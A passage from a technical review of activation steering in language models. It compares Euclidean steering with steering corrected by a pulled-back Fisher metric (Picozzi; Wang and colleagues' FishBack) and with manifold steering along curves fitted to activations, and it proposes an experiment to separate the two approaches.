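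The example with father, mother and friend shows how much this can matter. With λ = (−2, 1) and the probe (2, 0), the Euclidean step in h points along (1, 0) in each of three simple versions of the later layers.

| What the later layers do to a step | Euclidean step as it reaches λ | KL relative to the cheapest step | Cheapest step in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | (1, 0) | 1.6 | (1, 0.96) |
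| Add its first coordinate to its second | (1, 1) | 1.0 | (1, −0.04) |
| Subtract its first coordinate from its second | (1, −1) | 3.5 | (1, 1.96) |

Euclidean steering happens to be almost perfect with the second version, but with the third it changes the prediction three and a half times as much as necessary.

In real networks G is nearly singular, so both Wang and colleagues and Picozzi add a multiple of a fixed matrix to G before inverting it. The argument that off-target change stays low also relies on the same assumptions as dual steering, an exact probe and factorisable predictions. G as defined here covers a step at one position in the text. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) applies the same construction to every position and scores each one by the trace of its part of the pulled-back matrix, which sums sensitivity over all directions. Positions after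 the predicted one score zero because this type of transformer passes information only from earlier positions to later ones.

### How far the formula can be trusted

Picozzi checked the formula in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, using 11 models from six families with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. He computed the predicted KL divergence, ½ δᵀGδ, then changed the activations a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network and measured the actual KL divergence. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Any smooth network obeys the formula for small enough steps, so the check shows only that G was computed correctly and that steps large enough to have a measurable effect were still small enough for the formula to hold.

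Predicting the advantage over Euclidean steering is harder. Picozzi calculated in advance how many times more KL a Euclidean step would cause than a corrected step with the same effect on the objective. In 3,515 measurements on the same number of models, the actual ratio was typically 0.967 times the predicted one. Across the three step sizes he tried, the average of this fraction over models fell from 0.918 for the smallest to 0.755 for the largest. So the advantage shrinks as steps grow, though most of it remains at these sizes.

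### FishBack on three verb forms

Wang and colleagues tested whether the correction helps with the larger changes that steering usually aims for. They steered GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B towards the third person, the -ing form and the past tense, with 50 to 100 contexts per concept at each layer. FishBack takes up to 30 steps and solves for a new direction before each one.

Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small. This is infeasible for a model with 8 billion parameters, so there they kept only the 1,000 most likely tokens and the 50 directions in which G is largest, and calculated J once per prompt. The setup takes about as much compute as 280 partial runs of the model. Recomputing J at every step took about 30 times as much compute and gave worse results, which is odd for a method whose justification is local. They attribute the worse results to the errors that each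 new estimate introduces.

The experiments compared FishBack with five existing methods. CAA adds the difference between the mean activations of two groups of prompts, and ActAdd does the same with a single pair of prompts. ITI uses probes of individual attention heads, while ReFT and Representation Surgery fit their interventions to examples. The table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target KL to FishBack's at equal concept probability.

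| Compared with FishBack | GPT-2 Small, four layers | Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Best of the five in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

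Results varied widely around the medians. On GPT-2 Small, CAA did less damage than FishBack in 31% of cases. ActAdd's ratio of 6.52 covers only the cases in which it reached the target, and at layer 3 it reached one target in eight.

The ablation in the last row gives the clearest evidence about the geometry because both runs use the same probe and procedure. Using the metric reduces off-target KL by about a quarter on GPT-2 Small, 44% on Llama and 59% on Qwen. The Qwen figure is the least reliable because the Euclidean version reached only 23 to 36% of its targets there, compared with 68 to 75% for FishBack, so the figure describes a minority of cases. All three figures measure only the relative odds of the unrelated tokens, which are just part of what dual steering is meant to preserve.

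Wang and colleagues also tried H without J at the middle layers. The off-target KL was 1.35 to 2.72 times FishBack's on GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 times on Qwen. In the early and middle layers of the two larger models, H hardly changed the direction of q, so the result was close to Euclidean steering. On GPT-2 Small, H did change the direction, but it did worse than Euclidean steering at three of the four layers. Llama showed no significant difference on the same test, because too few cases reached every target.

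A cruder shortcut can still help identify steering vectors that will fail. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* multiplies a middle-layer steering vector by the unembedding matrix, ignoring the later layers, and measures how strongly the result favours the target token. Across 27 families of concepts in Gemma-2-2B, this measure had a correlation of 0.73 with the rise in the target's probability. For parity, "odd" ranked 13,440th in the vocabulary, and steering had almost no effect. In the same experiments, a vector's Euclidean length had a correlation of 0.96 with the KL divergence it caused, so length has some use for comparing vectors that belong to different concepts.

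### The missing gain in deep layers

FishBack's gain over the Euclidean version was no longer significant about three quarters of the way through each model, at layer 24 of Llama and layer 27 of Qwen. The table shows how many comparisons with the five methods and the ablation remained significant at each depth.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Deepest tested layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15 of 17 | 10 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
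| Qwen3-8B | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

This seems hard to reconcile with the 2026 results of Park and colleagues, who found a benefit at the last layer. It is unclear why the correction would stop helping three quarters of the way through the network and then help again at the end.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the eigenvalues of G becoming more equal. The condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, fell by a factor of 3 in Llama and 40 in Qwen from the earliest to the deepest tested layer, which lowers the largest possible gain. This explanation fits Qwen better than Llama. Most of Llama's significant results disappeared between layers 16 and 24, but its condition number barely changed, from about 4,000 to 3,900. In GPT-2 Small, the condition number changed by less than a factor of two, and the gain persisted at layer 11, the deepest tested.

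The way FishBack applies its steps may also be responsible. The solved direction, G⁻¹q, can be nearly perpendicular to q, and reaching the target along it would then take impractically long steps. Wang and colleagues therefore combine q with the part of G⁻¹q perpendicular to it, in proportions that fix the combined direction's cosine with q at 0.5 on the larger models and 0.3 on GPT-2 Small.

That can overshoot. If every step is scaled so that its part along q has length 1, FishBack's step, with a cosine of 0.5 to q, has a perpendicular part of length 1.73. If the optimal step's perpendicular part has length s, the Euclidean step differs from the optimal one by s and FishBack's step by |1.73 − s|. For small steps, the extra KL grows with the square of this difference, so the two break even at s = 0.87, where the optimal step has a cosine of 0.76 with q. When that cosine is above 0.76, FishBack's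 step should add more KL than the Euclidean one.

The median cosines of the solved directions were 0.71 and 0.68 at the early layers of Llama and Qwen, 0.75 and 0.76 at the middle layers, and 0.82 and 0.87 at the deepest. These values predict a gain in the early layers, roughly a tie in the middle and a loss in the deepest, which matches the table except for Qwen's middle layer. The calculation is rough, since it uses medians, ignores the added regularising term and concerns the KL of the whole prediction. But it means the fixed angle could partly explain the missing gain, which would then be weak evidence about the geometry.

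A null result at three quarters of the depth also does not contradict a gain at the output layer, because a quarter of the network lies between the two. The two teams measured different things as well. The clearest benefit of dual steering was a smaller leak from the verb pairs, which FishBack's measure does not include.

Picozzi, who doesn't fix the angle, also found that the advantage shrinks with depth. In Pythia-410M, it was largest at early to middle layers and smaller near the output, where G was less uneven. The gain therefore does seem to shrink in late layers, but its disappearance there may be specific to FishBack. Testing one method with one measure at every layer of a single model, up to λ itself, would settle this.

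### Larger gains over gradient steps

In Picozzi's own steering experiments, Euclidean paths accumulated 11 to 127 times as much KL as corrected paths that produced the same change in the objective. These factors are much larger than FishBack's. The experiments covered 216 prompts and 16 models, and Picozzi recomputed both the corrected and the Euclidean direction after every step.

These factors are hard to compare with FishBack's for several reasons. The largest change in this test was 0.4 in the objective. For a single pair of words, that would raise a concept probability from 0.5 to 0.6, whereas Wang and colleagues raised it as high as 0.9. Picozzi added up the KL of the whole prediction, which is the quantity the corrected step minimises. His Euclidean steps follow the gradient of the objective, so the factors don't measure how the correction compares with the usual practice of adding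 a difference between mean activations.

He steered two instruction-tuned Qwen models with under 2 billion parameters away from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), towards true statements about capital cities, and towards a writing style. At equal average change, the corrected steps had lower off-target KL, by factors of 8 to 74 for sycophancy, 30 to 190 for capital cities, and 4 to 550 for writing style. Each comparison averages over 12 prompts, and the wide ranges suggest the gain depends heavily on the setting.

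G is specific to one prompt, which is a practical drawback. Picozzi therefore computed a single steering vector from four donor prompts, using G averaged over four reference prompts whose predictions he wanted to protect, and added it to eight new prompts. In four models with 410 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the vector shifted the models' outputs on the new prompts in the intended direction on average in all 24 settings. It also changed the reference continuations about 3 to 6 times less than the Euclidean vector did. Because the eight prompts were new, the first result shows that the steering effect transfers. The experiment did not test whether the protection transfers, since Picozzi measured it on continuations of the same four reference prompts he used to compute the average.

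He used the same method to edit facts in GPT-2, on 30 records from CounterFact, a collection of statements with deliberately false replacements. For each record he computed one vector and added it whenever a rule recognised a matching prompt. The corrected and Euclidean vectors both raised the log-odds of the new answer by 5. The Euclidean ones caused 10.6 times as much KL divergence among the other tokens as the corrected ones did (95% interval 8.5 to 13.4). This is stronger evidence than the small-step results, because adding 5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 150.

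The pulled-back metric G can also predict the effect of changes that were chosen without it. In Pythia-410M, Picozzi switched off individual sparse autoencoder features 303 times. The KL divergence predicted from G had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength.

### How few directions matter

G is concentrated in a few directions. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, Wang and colleagues measured a median effective rank of 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In the two larger models, which have 4,096 dimensions, the median effective rank was between 3 and 6, but they computed it only within the 50 directions they had kept.

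Kerce (2026), in *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers*, sees this concentration as a hazard for linear steering. In standard transformers with 516-dimensional vectors, he found that H had an effective rank of only 8 at intermediate layers. He compared four kinds of model with equal vocabularies and parameter counts, with and without two design changes. Stream separation, introduced by Kerce and Fox (2026) in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, helped most. It splits a model's internal state into a part that attention updates and a part that the feed-forward layers update, and it raised the effective rank by up to 22. Training every layer to predict the next token directly helped less.

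Kerce also reports that the cosine between a concept's primal and dual directions predicts how well steering works at a given layer, with a threshold near 0.3. An engineer could use this to choose a layer without computing any steering path. But the result comes from small models built for the experiment, and Wang and colleagues' test without J suggests that the geometry of H alone can be misleading at inner layers.

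When the effective rank is low, a Euclidean steering vector that leans slightly into one of the few sensitive directions can change the prediction a great deal. Correcting the vector with G⁻¹ also becomes less safe, because G⁻¹ favours directions to which the prediction barely responds, and steps along these may be harmless only when they are short. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, the solved direction had a median cosine of 0.13 with q. At that cosine, a step along the solved direction must be almost eight times as long as the Euclidean step to change the score equally, and G does not keep such a step near states that the network normally produces.

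*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures curvature with the matrix of second derivatives of a loss that scores the steered behaviour, averaged over many inputs. It separates sharp from flat directions by the size of the matrix's eigenvalues. Unlike G, which describes the whole next-token prediction, this matrix describes the behaviour to be changed.

### Learning the curve from activations

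The alternative is to steer along the shape that natural activations form. When Llama-3.1 8B is given questions such as "What day comes five days after Sunday?", its activations fall into seven clusters, one for each day of the week, arranged in a rough circle. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that steering along the straight line from Monday to Friday, which cuts across the circle, makes the model predict tokens that aren't days. Steering along the circle moves the prediction from Monday to Tuesday and on to Friday, one day at a time.

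In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) call this manifold steering. They fit one curve or surface to the activations and another to the output distributions, then compare the two. They found similar results for other cyclic and ordered concepts, for tasks in which the prompt defines a network of relations, and for a model that predicts video. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) proposed a related method, curveball steering. Wang and colleagues describe it as fitting a curved surface to activations with kernel PCA, a nonlinear way of finding the main directions of variation.

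The best argument for these methods is that a curve through real activations stays near states that the later layers have learned to handle, however long the path, whereas G gives guarantees only for small steps. The curve also suits concepts with many ordered values, such as days of the week. A probe that separates Friday from Monday does not specify where Wednesday lies.

Part of the disagreement is about what steering should produce partway between two answers. Halfway from Monday to Friday, an intervention that is ideal by the off-target measures would split the probability between those two days and leave the rest unchanged. With manifold steering, the expected answer at that point is Wednesday, which those measures count as off-target change. An engineer who wants to replace one answer with another may prefer the split, but when a model is uncertain about a date, its probability is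 more likely to be spread over neighbouring days.

At least for cyclic concepts, someone who knows which outputs to pass through can recover much of the activation curve from the output side. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched, without using the activation curve, for changes to the activations that would make the outputs follow the natural sequence of days. The resulting path bent in the same way as the activation curve. They measured distances between outputs with the Hellinger distance, which for small changes is proportional to the Fisher–Rao distance and so agrees with the ruler H. Picozzi likewise found that weekdays and months trace nearly closed rotations in the geometry of predictions.

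| | Pulled-back metric | Curve fitted to activations |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The later layers' derivatives and a probe at the output layer | Activations from prompts that cover the concept's values |
| When the work happens | For each prompt, or once for an average over prompts | Once for each concept |
| What it guarantees | The least change in the prediction for a small step with a given effect on the probe | No minimum; the path stays near natural activations if the curve fits them |
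| Effect of a change of coordinates | None, if the regularising term changes too | Can change the fitted curve |
| Where it is weakest | Long steps | Concepts with only two values, such as "maintain" and "maintains" |

When there are only two clusters and no contexts fall between them, nothing determines how a curve from one to the other should bend. FishBack's tests on verb forms therefore can't distinguish between the two approaches, and nobody seems to have tried the pulled-back metric on Goodfire's weekday task.

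### An experiment that would separate them

A fair test would use the weekday questions at one middle layer of one model and compare three paths from each starting prompt: a straight line, the fitted curve, and repeated steps with G recomputed at each step. It should score two tasks separately because the methods are designed for different goals.

The easier task is to replace Monday with Friday. A test would compare the pulled-back metric with the fitted curve at equal odds of Friday over Monday, measuring how much probability remains on the two days together and how much the probabilities of other tokens change. The pulled-back metric should do better for small changes. If the fitted curve did better for large changes even by these measures, staying near natural activations would matter more than following the local geometry.

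In the other task, both methods follow the same route through the outputs, from Monday through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. Steps that use G can do this by aiming for each day in turn. If these steps retrace the circle in the activations, the fitted curve summarizes what the output geometry already determines. If they reach the same predictions through activations far from the circle, researchers can't tell from the next-token probabilities which path is better. They would then have to let the model generate more text, because G measures only the effect on the next token, and a distorted internal state can still affect later words through attention.
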